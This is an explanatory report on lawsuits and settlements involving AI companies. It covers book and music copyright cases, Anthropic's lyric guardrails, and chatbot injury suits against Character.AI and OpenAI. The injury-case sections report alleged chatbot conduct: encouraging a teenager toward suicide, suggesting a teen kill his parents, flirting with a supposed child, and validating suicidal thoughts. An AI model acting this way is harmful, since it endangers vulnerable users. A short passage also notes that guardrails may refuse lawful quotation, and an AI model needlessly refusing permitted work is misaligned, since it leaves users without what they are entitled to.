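- The journalist John Carreyrou and five other authors sued Anthropic and other AI companies in December 2025. Chicken Soup for the Soul, a publisher, filed a nearly identical suit in March 2026, according to Anthropic's court filing *Anthropic consolidation* (2026).
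- Daniel Gilbert sued in May 2026 and wants the court to rule that Wiley, his publisher, cannot share in anything he wins.
- More than 100 authors sued in June 2026 over nearly 500 works, according to EIN Presswire's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* (2026), and named two of Anthropic's founders as defendants.

The Carreyrou plaintiffs wrote in their complaint that class settlements let AI companies end valuable claims at "bargain-basement rates". Their own lawsuit has moved slowly. A judge made them sue each company separately, as Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reported. Anthropic then argued that a three-year time limit bars their amended claims, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*. The two sides have agreed to hold a mediation session by 14 June 2027, but the court's rules require them to choose a process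 of this kind, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026).

The result will be the best available test of the price the class accepted, but an imperfect one, because there are far fewer holdouts to pay. Even the maximum of $150,000 for each of the 1,802 works would cost Anthropic about $270 million. The company could afford to pay a few hundred holdouts ten times the class rate to avoid a trial, but paying everyone that much would have required a $15 billion fund.

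### The Google Books settlement

An earlier class settlement over digital books would have covered future sales as well as past copying. Google had scanned millions of library books without the copyright owners' permission, and in 2008 it reached a deal with authors and publishers. Google would have paid owners for the books already scanned, then sold online access to out-of-print books and shared the revenue. The deal would have bound owners who did not opt out, including those nobody could find.

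Judge Denny Chin rejected an amended version of the Google Books settlement in 2011. He objected that it would release claims over future conduct outside the scope of the lawsuit and give Google an advantage over rivals who had not copied books without permission. He thought Congress should decide who may exploit books without a known owner. Publishers Weekly's *Opening Shots* (2025) contrasted the years of argument over that settlement with the few months the lawyers in the Anthropic case needed to reach theirs.

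Alsup drew the same contrast when he approved the narrower Anthropic deal. It pays about ten times Google's highest offer per book, and authors can still sue over what Anthropic does next. A licence covering future training would have been open to the objections Chin raised. It would have bound hundreds of thousands of owners to terms negotiated by a few lawyers, and given Anthropic access to books that its competitors would have had to license one by one.

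The Google Books case continued after 2011. Chin ruled in 2013 that the scanning was fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. The rulings gave the public a clear answer, but the authors received nothing. In *Bartz*, the settlement paid the class but ended the Ninth Circuit's chance to review Alsup's ruling on training. Class counsel were right to take the money because they owed a duty to the class, not the public.

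Courts may still provide the answer in other cases. Authors suing Meta lost on fair use before a different judge and asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal, pointing to conflicting rulings, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. In October a judge hearing music publishers' suit over song lyrics called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported.

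### Whether the price deters other developers

Whether a settlement deters companies depends on the cost of breaking the law compared with the gain from it. Critics quoted in The Conference Board's *Judge Preliminarily Approves Settlement in Anthropic Copyright Case* (2025) instead compared the $1.5 billion with Anthropic's valuation, saying that it was less than 1 per cent and might not deter anyone. If the 482,460 books had cost $20 each, Anthropic could have bought them all for about $9.6 million, so piracy cost it about 155 times as much. A developer that expected a one in ten chance of being caught would still face an average cost of about $311 for each registered book it could have bought for $20. If Anthropic's statement about its training data is right, it paid the $1.5 billion for files its commercial products never used.

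Piracy is also faster than buying and scanning books, and a company that expects to win by moving first may accept having to pay a large sum years later. The settlement required no payment for unregistered books.

The settlement's main effect on developers that have already downloaded pirated books is that they can now expect plaintiffs to start at about $3,000 for each registered work. Clearview's opponents similarly started from the earlier biometric settlements. The publishers' association said that many of Anthropic's competitors had used the same kinds of sites. The largest companies can pay $3,000 a work, but a start-up with the same files could not.

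The settlement price gives developers no reason to stop training on books they have bought. In *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026), some authors said that $3,100 per title was small compensation for the continuing threat they see in generative AI. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys and scans one copy of each of their books would owe them only their royalties on those sales.

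## Music companies' deals with Suno, Udio and Anthropic

Record labels and music publishers usually sue in their own names, so their settlements don't need a fairness hearing, unlike the one over Anthropic's pirated books. Since January 2025, such deals have limited which song lyrics Claude may reproduce and what people may do with the songs they make on Suno and Udio, which generate complete songs from written requests.

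### Anthropic's guardrails against reproducing lyrics

A publisher usually controls the copyright in a song's words and music, and a label usually controls the copyright in the recording. In October 2023 eight publishers, including Concord, ABKCO and several Universal companies, sued Anthropic over the lyrics of 500 songs. They alleged that Anthropic had trained Claude on the lyrics and that Claude reproduced them on request. They sought a court order that, while the case lasted, would require Anthropic to keep its guardrails, the measures meant to stop Claude from producing copyrighted text, and bar it from training new models on their lyrics.

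At a hearing in November 2024, Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended that the two sides agree on the guardrails, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails* (2024). They did so within five weeks. Lee signed Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) on 2 January 2025. It has four main terms:

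- Anthropic must keep its guardrails in current products and apply consistent ones to new models and products.
- It may change them as long as it does not materially reduce their effectiveness.
- While the case is pending, the publishers may report in writing that Claude is still reproducing or adapting their lyrics. Anthropic must investigate and reply in writing, explaining when and how it will fix the problem or stating that it will not.
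- The publishers can ask the judge to step in quickly, and she can enforce the agreement.

The publishers can check compliance by asking Claude for a lyric. But the agreement sets no maximum failure rate and appoints no outside tester, so the two sides could easily disagree about whether a change has weakened the guardrails. The reporting procedure also ends when the lawsuit does.

Anthropic and the music publishers both signed a clause stating that their agreement on guardrails was not an admission of wrongdoing. That clause contradicts Universal's statement, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved ‘guardrails’ in Anthropic AI dispute*, that the court's approval was "effectively acknowledging the merits of our claims". Anthropic gave up little at the time because it already had the guardrails. The publishers' main gain was that Anthropic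 could no longer drop the guardrails from its next model.

Songwriters whose publishers did not sue may benefit from the same guardrails, but they cannot use the reporting procedure. Reservoir, an independent music company, filed its own suit against Anthropic in October 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell* (2026).

Claude's users had no part in the agreement either. A reviewer who wants to quote a verse may get a refusal, even though quoting it is often lawful. Anthropic has a commercial reason to avoid needless refusals, but users cannot complain to a judge about guardrails that are too strict, as publishers can about ones that are too loose.

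### What the agreement left to the judge

The agreement did not settle whether Anthropic may train on lyrics. In March 2025, Lee refused to ban such training while the case continued. She found that money could make up for any harm (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*) and that the proposed order was too broad (Loeb & Loeb, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025).

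Both sides have since asked Judge Lee to decide the main questions without a trial. The publishers complain that Anthropic's AI produces copied lyrics, distorted versions of them, and new lyrics that compete with human songs. They argue that Anthropic added guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them, that training is fair use, and that the publishers' own agents had prompted many of the example outputs. It also quoted Universal telling investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue", according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

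Guardrails against copying do little about new AI-generated lyrics that compete with human ones. The publishers say such lyrics are flooding streaming services, and Lee must decide whether they count against Anthropic. At a hearing on 21 October 2026 she seemed open to treating both the training and some "mash-up" lyrics as fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output, Law360 reported. There was no sign of a ruling by early December.

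The publishers have also filed a $3 billion suit over more than 20,000 songs and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a defendant. The guardrails may have made this suit harder to prove. In August, Anthropic argued that the publishers had given no example of an infringing output, and noted that they acknowledged its expanded guardrails (MLex, *Anthropic says music publishers still can't show copyright infringement in US case*, 2026). A judge dismissed the claims on 4 November but allowed the publishers to try again (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

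### Suno and Udio: licences in place of lawsuits

Universal, Warner and Sony sued Suno and Udio in June 2024 for training on their recordings without permission. In one of their examples, a request for 1950s rock and roll with an energetic male singer and guitarist produced 29 tracks that resembled Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode".

Universal settled with Udio on 29 October 2025. It licensed recordings and compositions for a new subscription service trained on "licensed and authorized" music, according to Manatt's *What UMG’s AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists*. Warner settled with Udio in November and with Suno days later. As part of the Suno deal, Warner transferred Songkick, a concert listings service, to Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*.

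| | Publishers and Anthropic | Universal and Udio | Warner and Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | January 2025 | October 2025 | November 2025 |
| Limit on the product | Guardrails against copied lyrics | Licensed service; songs stay on the platform | Licensed models; limits on downloads |
| Training | Still in dispute | Licensed | Licensed |
| Full terms public? | Yes | No | No |
| Who can enforce it | The publishers, through the judge | The two companies | The two companies |

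Udio switched off downloads as soon as it settled with Universal. After users protested, it restored them for 48 hours so that people could save songs they had already made. Its planned service, reportedly called Starstruck, will let users make covers, remixes and new tracks based on artists who have opted in. The rights holders, not the users, will reportedly own the results.

Warner and Suno announced looser limits. Free users would be able to play and share their songs but not download them, and most paying users would have a monthly cap on downloads. Suno also said it would retire its existing models once licensed ones were ready. In September 2026 it released v6, a model trained on licensed music (Boisvert, 2026, *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*).

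Retiring a model does not necessarily remove what it learned, because a developer can build the new model from the old one or train it on songs the old one generated. Universal and Sony, which have not settled with Suno, sued again on 18 September, alleging that Suno had indirectly trained v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

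The new suit covers 60,202 recordings, compared with 560 in the original one. The judge had told the labels to bring the extra works in a separate case, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). At $150,000 per work, the maximum award rises from $84 million to about $9 billion. Suno would pay about $187 million for the same recordings at the Bartz settlement's price per work. The longer list adds to the pressure on Suno to settle, as a long list of works did on Anthropic.

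Suno admits using a downloading program to take training audio from YouTube, but claims fair use and says the labels misused their copyrights, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second case until the judge decides fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

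Sony is also still suing Udio. In April 2026 a judge let Sony pursue a claim that Udio had evaded YouTube's protections against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026).

If the remaining labels settle too, their cases will end without a ruling on fair use. In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and publishers, sued Suno and won (Green, 2026, *Humans 1, AI 0*). Suno disagreed with the Munich judgment and was considering an appeal (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*).

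### Labels bargaining over other people's music

A label usually owns the recording and owes the artist whatever their contract promises, so it is not strictly the musician's agent. But the agency problem is similar, because musicians cannot watch the negotiations they depend on or reject the resulting deal.

Suppose an AI company pays a label $100 million, and the label's contracts give artists 25 per cent of licence income. If the whole sum is a licence fee, artists receive $25 million. If the label instead takes $60 million in fees and $40 million in shares, and its contracts don't cover shares, artists receive $15 million. The AI company pays the same amount, but the label keeps $10 million that would otherwise have gone to artists. Data about which artists' styles are popular could also be worth a lot to a label without earning musicians anything.

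No public evidence shows that a label made such a trade, but the Songkick sale illustrates why outsiders cannot rule it out. The sale of this concert listings business was part of the settlement, and its price is not a royalty on any song.

Opting in gives well-known artists some control. mxdwn, a music news site, reported that the labels agreed to let the companies train new models on the music of artists who had opted in, with a promise of payment. Session musicians, who are hired to play on other people's records, are in a weaker position. The union that represents many of them sued Universal and Warner in June 2026.

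The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) relies on a clause in the union's contract with the labels that covers recordings made since 1954. When a label uses a recording for a purpose outside the contract, it must pay the musicians who played on it and tell the union which recording it licensed, to whom and for what. The union says it has received neither money nor information. Although it officially represents the musicians, it had not seen most of the deal terms, so it had to describe them "on information and belief".

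Universal called the clause "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision", meaning it applies only where another union agreement already sets a rate. Warner accused the union of using the court to gain leverage in contract talks, where AI is a central issue. Universal had also said it would rather negotiate, according to Nyheter24's *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026).

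Universal's argument is reasonable on payment. The clause ties the amount to what another union agreement would require, and if no agreement covers AI training, a judge would have to invent a price. The argument is weaker on disclosure, because a label can name the recordings it has licensed without a rate. Judge Edgardo Ramos is considering the labels' requests to dismiss the case. If he refuses, the labels might have to disclose the deals, Houghton (2026) noted in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*. No decision had been reported by early December.

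The public statements about sharing revenue are vague. Universal expected its Udio licences to produce income for artists and songwriters, and Warner's chief executive called the Suno deal "a victory for the creative community that benefits everyone". Neither gives a percentage or explains how the label would divide money for past copying. Houghton's claim that labels keep all the proceeds goes further than the evidence, which is strongest for session players.

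Musicians sided with music companies while the companies were suing. In March 2026, the Artist Rights Alliance, the Music Artists Coalition and Songwriters of North America joined the labels' and publishers' trade associations in a brief against Anthropic, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*. They all wanted AI companies to pay for music, but a settlement also raises the question of who gets the money, as it did for authors and publishers in Bartz.

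### Users, small developers and independent musicians

People who paid for Udio lost a feature because of a lawsuit they were not part of. Unlike class members, they had no chance to object. Many users of these services are musicians. NPR's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026) describes customers ranging from hobbyists to independent musicians and Grammy-winning producers.

Licences also favour large developers. If a label asks for at least $20 million a year, a service with a million subscribers pays $20 per subscriber, while a start-up with 20,000 pays $1,000 per subscriber. A developer that has already paid has little reason to want a court to rule that training is free. Each licence could help labels argue that a market for training rights exists and that unlicensed developers harm it, although Anthropic disputes that publishers can claim such a market.

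A standard licence open to everyone could reduce this advantage. STIM, a Swedish royalty collection society, has devised one for AI training, according to *Universal Music Group and music generator Udio struck a deal*. It would help small developers only if its price rose with their revenue and enough copyright owners took part.

Independent musicians may have recordings in the same training data but receive nothing from the labels' settlements. Jason Isbell and several others have filed a proposed class action against Suno, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*.

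On the other hand, independent musicians may benefit from download limits they did nothing to obtain, because a song that cannot leave Udio cannot compete with theirs on streaming services. The streaming service Deezer was receiving almost 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026 and nearly 90,000 by October, but these made up only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. Download limits may therefore matter less for musicians' income than one would expect from the number of uploads.

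### Faster than a statute, and easier to undo

The guardrails agreement came about 15 months after the first complaint, and Udio changed its service on the day it settled. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law in that time, and three years after the publishers sued, the court has not decided whether Anthropic may train on lyrics. Starstruck's opt-in rule gives artists a choice that a judge might not have been able to order in a copyright case.

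The deals were quick partly because each defendant gave up something it could do without. Anthropic agreed to keep guardrails it already had, and Udio gave up downloads in exchange for licences. The publishers got no concession from Anthropic on training, which matters more to its business.

The speed also depended on leaving other people out, which makes the limits less secure for them. Anthropic's promises are public, and it would risk a return to Lee's court if it weakened its guardrails. Udio, by contrast, could restore downloads or drop the opt-in rule if Universal and Warner agreed, and artists who relied on those limits might learn of the change only afterward.

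## Chatbot injury cases settled in private: Character.AI, Google and OpenAI

The music companies kept most of their contracts secret but announced the main limits on their products. The families who sued over harm to their children from Character.AI's chatbots settled in January 2026 without disclosing any terms. None of these suits was a class action, so each family could refuse its own deal, which gave them more control than class members have. But nobody in the talks represented the other teenagers who used the product.

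### A 14-year-old's death and a claim of defective design

Character.AI lets people create and talk to chatbots that imitate real or fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using it shortly after he turned 14 and became attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide in February 2024. According to court documents cited in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it moments before his death.

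His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024. Google had rehired both founders that August and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Families' lawyers argued that the founders had developed the underlying technology while working at Google.

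Garcia's main claim was that the app was a defective product. She alleged that it imitated a human companion, lacked proper safeguards for minors and did not respond adequately when her son talked about harming himself. Under strict liability, a maker can owe damages for a dangerous defect even if the plaintiff can't prove carelessness. Suing over the design also helped Garcia avoid the constitutional protection for speech, a strong defence for a company accused of causing harm with words.

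Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go forward on 21 May 2025. She held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its defects and not from "ideas or expressions" within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Under that distinction, a complaint that a chatbot had voiced a bleak view of life would probably fail, but a complaint that the app let a child continue a sexual role-play without checking his age could succeed. Conway also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

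The ruling did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the ruling would lead plaintiffs' lawyers to bring more cases, and warned that early wins might give "false hope". More cases followed, but Garcia's settled before a jury or an appeals court could test the theory.

### Five settlements and a joint statement

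A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had reached an agreement with all the defendants. The defendants also settled four other families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. One involved a 17-year-old whose chatbot had allegedly suggested that murdering his parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The filings described a "settlement in principle" and contained no admission of liability. Conway's court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the two sides 90 days to complete the deal or show good cause to reopen the case, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reported.

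Almost a week later, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, the firm representing the families, issued a joint statement. They said they would keep working together on youth safety and that the families would continue their "education and advocacy efforts". The statement praised the company for "innovative and decisive steps" on teen safety and said it would press the rest of the industry to adopt similar standards.

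The statement does not bind Character.AI. It sets no minimum age, deadline or test, and it gives nobody the right to sue if the company changes its mind. The settlement contracts may contain binding promises, but only the families could enforce them, and other parents would not know about them. The statement's reference to advocacy suggests that the families kept some freedom to speak about AI safety in general. It is unknown whether they may discuss what they learned from the company's internal documents.

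### The chat ban came before the settlement

Character.AI's most important product change was barring users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It announced the change ten weeks before the settlement filing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues |
| December 2024 | Texas's attorney general opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed |
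| September 2025 | Garcia and another plaintiff's mother testify to the US Senate |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces the ban |
| Late November 2025 | The ban takes effect |
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general write to AI companies about chatbot safeguards |
| 7 January 2026 | Court filing discloses the settlement |
| 8 January 2026 | Kentucky sues |

The settlement therefore can't have required the company to introduce the ban, although it may require the company to keep it. The lawsuits could still have led to the ban. Conway's ruling meant that the company might have to explain its design to a jury, and every new teenage user was a possible future plaintiff. The two sides may also have been negotiating by October, in which case the ban could have been a step towards a deal.

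There were other pressures at the time. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating how chatbots affect children. California enacted a law on companion chatbots in mid-October, and the day before the announcement two senators introduced a bill to bar minors from using AI companions. Earlier that month, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had found that a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a reporter who had claimed to be a child (Fortune, 2025). The letter from the 42 attorneys general came too late to influence the decision.

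These causes overlap too much to separate using public evidence. Press coverage and the Senate hearing drew heavily on the families' cases, so the lawsuits probably contributed a good deal indirectly, even if the company acted mainly to get ahead of legislation. But that influence came from the complaints and the public testimony, neither of which depended on the settlement.

The families' lawyers also disagreed about how good the change was. Matthew Bergman, the founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, said it was "the only time in 30 years of litigation" that he had seen a company take responsibility in this way, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, a non-profit that worked with his firm on Garcia's case, called it a "good first step" and questioned how the company would carry it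 out. Bergman's praise may have been sincere and may have helped his clients in the negotiations, but it also gave Character.AI a quotation to use against later critics.

### One law firm, several families

A lawyer for an individual client must tell the client about settlement offers and follow the client's decision. The main agency problem here is that one firm represents many clients against the same company. Duffy reported that Bergman represented the plaintiffs in all five settled cases. In November 2025, his firm and Tech Justice Law had six cases pending against Character.AI and represented several more families who had not yet sued, according to the petition behind San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026).

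Sharing a firm helps families because the same engineers' testimony and internal documents matter to all of them, and few could pay for the experts on their own. But it can also set clients against each other. Suppose a company offers five families $20 million, on condition that all of them accept, and their lawyers take a third. One family refuses its $4 million share because it wants a public trial. The lawyers would earn only $1.3 million from that family's share, but its refusal puts their whole $6.7 million fee at risk. They have a strong reason to persuade the family to accept, and the other four clients will want them to.

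The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.8(g), which most states have adopted in some form, bars a lawyer from taking part in a group settlement unless each client gives informed consent in a signed document. The lawyer must first tell each client what claims the deal covers and what every other client will get. In a 2006 opinion, the association added that clients should also know the total settlement and the lawyers' total fees and costs. A majority of the families therefore cannot bind the rest, whereas class counsel and a judge can bind a class.

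The five deals became public on the same day, which fits a group settlement but does not prove one. If the company negotiated with each family separately, the rule would not apply. Another professional rule, 5.6(b), bars lawyers from agreeing in a settlement not to represent future clients, so Character.AI could not have bought a promise from Bergman's firm never to sue it again. Other firms can still sue, and Gibbs Mura (2026) announced a new case against the company in August.

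Lawyers can also end up in disputes with each other in cases that aren't class actions. Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that in February an Orlando law firm asked the federal court for a share of the fee from Garcia's settlement and said it had been "left in the dark" about the deal. A former lawyer at the firm called its claims "baseless", and the judge ordered the firm to produce evidence. A fee dispute is one of the few ways the size of a confidential settlement might become public.

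### What silence costs, and who pays for it

Many plaintiffs in injury cases want the company to change as well as pay. Garcia told the Senate that chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids", a concern that extends beyond her son. A company can offer a plaintiff like her more money if she accepts limits on what she can say.

Suppose a company offers a family $6 million for a confidential settlement or $4.5 million for an open one. After a fee of one third, choosing the open settlement would cost the family $1 million and its lawyers $500,000. A lawyer who cares only about this fee would recommend the confidential settlement. A lawyer with 20 similar cases might prefer the open one, because a public settlement amount would help the next clients. If publicity would raise each of those 20 settlements by $200,000, secrecy would save the company $4 million, far more than the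 extra $1.5 million it would pay the first family. Most of that $4 million would come from the later families, who had no part in the agreement.

No public evidence shows that the Character.AI families accepted such a trade. However, Doe (2025), the mother of a boy in one of the other suits, told the Senate before the settlement that the company was "fighting to keep our lawsuit out of public view". She also said it had pressed her to take the dispute to private arbitration and then refused to take part. This is only her side's account, but if the company wanted privacy during the lawsuit, it probably wanted it in the settlement too.

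Critics of secret settlements usually object that they hide dangers from people who could still avoid them. Firestone settled suits over failing tyres confidentially for years before it recalled 6.5 million of them in August 2000. Defenders reply that secrecy makes companies more willing to settle and protects injured people's privacy. Privacy matters in the Character.AI cases because the evidence includes a dead child's sexual conversations. Secrecy also harms the public less than it did with the tyres, because the complaints had already described the alleged danger in detail. The Character.AI deals may still hide the company's internal evidence, the settlement amount and any promise about the product.

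Some states limit this kind of secrecy:

- Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act makes a contract clause unenforceable if it conceals a "public hazard", which can include a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. News organisations may challenge such a clause in court.
- Texas's Rule 76a presumes that certain settlement agreements are open to the public if they restrict information about probable dangers to public health or safety. It does not cover the amount paid.
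- California bans settlement clauses that hide the facts of certain sexual offences, including the sexual exploitation of a minor. The ban does not extend to dangerous products in general.

Florida's law is the most likely to matter because Garcia sued there. A challenger would have to show that a chatbot app is a public hazard, and Character.AI could answer that its ban on open-ended chat for teenagers had removed the danger. The challenger would also have to suspect that the settlement conceals something useful, which is hard to show without reading it. The law therefore does more to protect a family that wants to speak after signing than to help outsiders who want to know the terms.

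### The coordinated cases against OpenAI

Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, represented by the law firm Edelson and Tech Justice Law, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that the GPT-4o model had fostered his dependence on it and validated his suicidal thoughts. They also noted in their complaint that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but had not stopped conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible for his death.

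In November 2025 Bergman's firm and Tech Justice Law filed seven more cases, four of them over deaths, and asked for one judge to handle the whole group. They estimated that preparing the eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines and the estate of a woman killed by her son, both clients of Edelson, opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026 and coordinated 12 cases in San Francisco as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431 (JCCP 5431).

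The split among the plaintiffs shows that lawyers' interests can diverge even when every client has a large claim. The order paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to run them, so the Raines, who had sued first, had to wait for plaintiffs who sued later. A firm with the oldest and best-known case has the most to lose from sharing a timetable. The other firms benefit from sharing costs, and OpenAI can contest the shared legal issues in one place and eventually negotiate a settlement with everyone there. Each family would still have to consent to a settlement, because coordination does not turn the cases into a class action.

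In October 2026, Tech Justice Law and its partner firms filed four more cases, which they expect to join the group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Edelson has also filed separate federal cases, including seven over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and takes its cases entirely on contingency, according to its website (Edelson PC, 2026).

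All eight original cases include a claim under California's unfair competition law, which allows a judge to order a company to change its practices, in addition to any damages awarded under the other claims. The Raines' first complaint asked for age verification, parental controls, automatic endings to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Tech Justice Law has argued publicly for such orders. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing Technology Remedies* (2026), which Tech Justice Law helped write, concluded that money alone is unlikely to make products much safer. But if a family prefers a confidential payment, its lawyers must accept that choice, regardless of the positions they have published.

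OpenAI has changed ChatGPT without a settlement. On the day the Raines sued, it published a post about helping people in distress, and in September 2025 it introduced parental controls that can alert parents when a teenager seems to be in serious danger. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. As with Character.AI, outsiders can't tell how much of this was due to the lawsuits, and no court has ordered OpenAI to keep the changes. They matter far beyond the plaintiffs, because OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week.

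By early December 2026, none of the coordinated cases had gone to trial or ended in a publicly reported settlement. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described the families as still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible. The closest precedent for what may happen next is a social media case. Snap settled confidentially with a young woman a week before the first trial over addictive design, and TikTok settled with her hours before jury selection, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026). OpenAI will have the same reason to settle the strongest case just before a jury hears it.

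### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders the day after the settlement filing, in the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The suit covers the product as it stood after the ban, as well as before. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that children can get around the age limit by entering a false birthdate, and that Stories, a feature still open to minors, lets them set up violent or romantic scenes between chatbots. These allegations are unproven, but they contradict the joint statement's praise for the company, and a court can test them in public.

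The attorney general can also challenge the company's general conduct in court. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Design Litigation Yields Historic Verdicts Against Meta and Google* reports that some of New Mexico's claims against Meta did not depend on showing that the platform had harmed any one child, and that state attorneys general often have greater authority than private plaintiffs to seek changes in a company's practices. A family has to prove that a chatbot injured their child, which is hard when a teenager's distress may have several causes.

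A judgment in Kentucky's case would be public. A settlement almost certainly would be too, because the state's courts treat agreements made by public bodies as public records. Character.AI could still pay to avoid a trial, but it could not easily keep the terms secret. The families may have given up that openness in return for compensation, which Kentucky's suit is not designed to win for them. Google, which settled with the families, is not a defendant in the state's case.

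## Meta's consent judgment with the states: what changes when public officials settle

State attorneys general negotiated Meta's settlement over teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook, and it is a public court order, unlike the Character.AI families' confidential deals. On 26 August 2026, the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories gave up their claims in return for limits on how teenagers use both apps and about $12 billion over ten years, which could rise to $17.1 billion. Texas made a separate agreement that brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

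The states alleged that Meta designed its apps to make teenagers use them compulsively, misled the public about the risks, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Four of them, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial in Oakland on 18 August. They sought changes to the apps and roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). Meta denied the allegations and settled in the second week of the trial.

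### What Meta agreed to change

According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), these rules apply by default to users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day;
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.;
- no notifications overnight or during school hours;
- no counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

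Only a parent can lift the time limit or the night block. In *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, Rossini (2026) considered such defaults far more useful than a safety tool that a parent has to find and turn on. She added that the two-hour limit applies to a teenager's combined use of both apps across all accounts.

The settlement does less about the features that hold teenagers' attention. Meta must offer a feed that an algorithm has not personalised, but teenagers get the personalised one unless they switch. Infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts, was one of the features the states had attacked. It stays, with a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling. A 14-year-old who spends 90 minutes a day on Instagram may therefore see much the same feed as before.

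All these protections depend on Meta knowing who is a teenager. Within a year it must be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart, and meet set levels of accuracy. A 15-year-old the system mistakes for an adult gets none of the limits. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected that the settlement will "subject all users to invasive age assurance" (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

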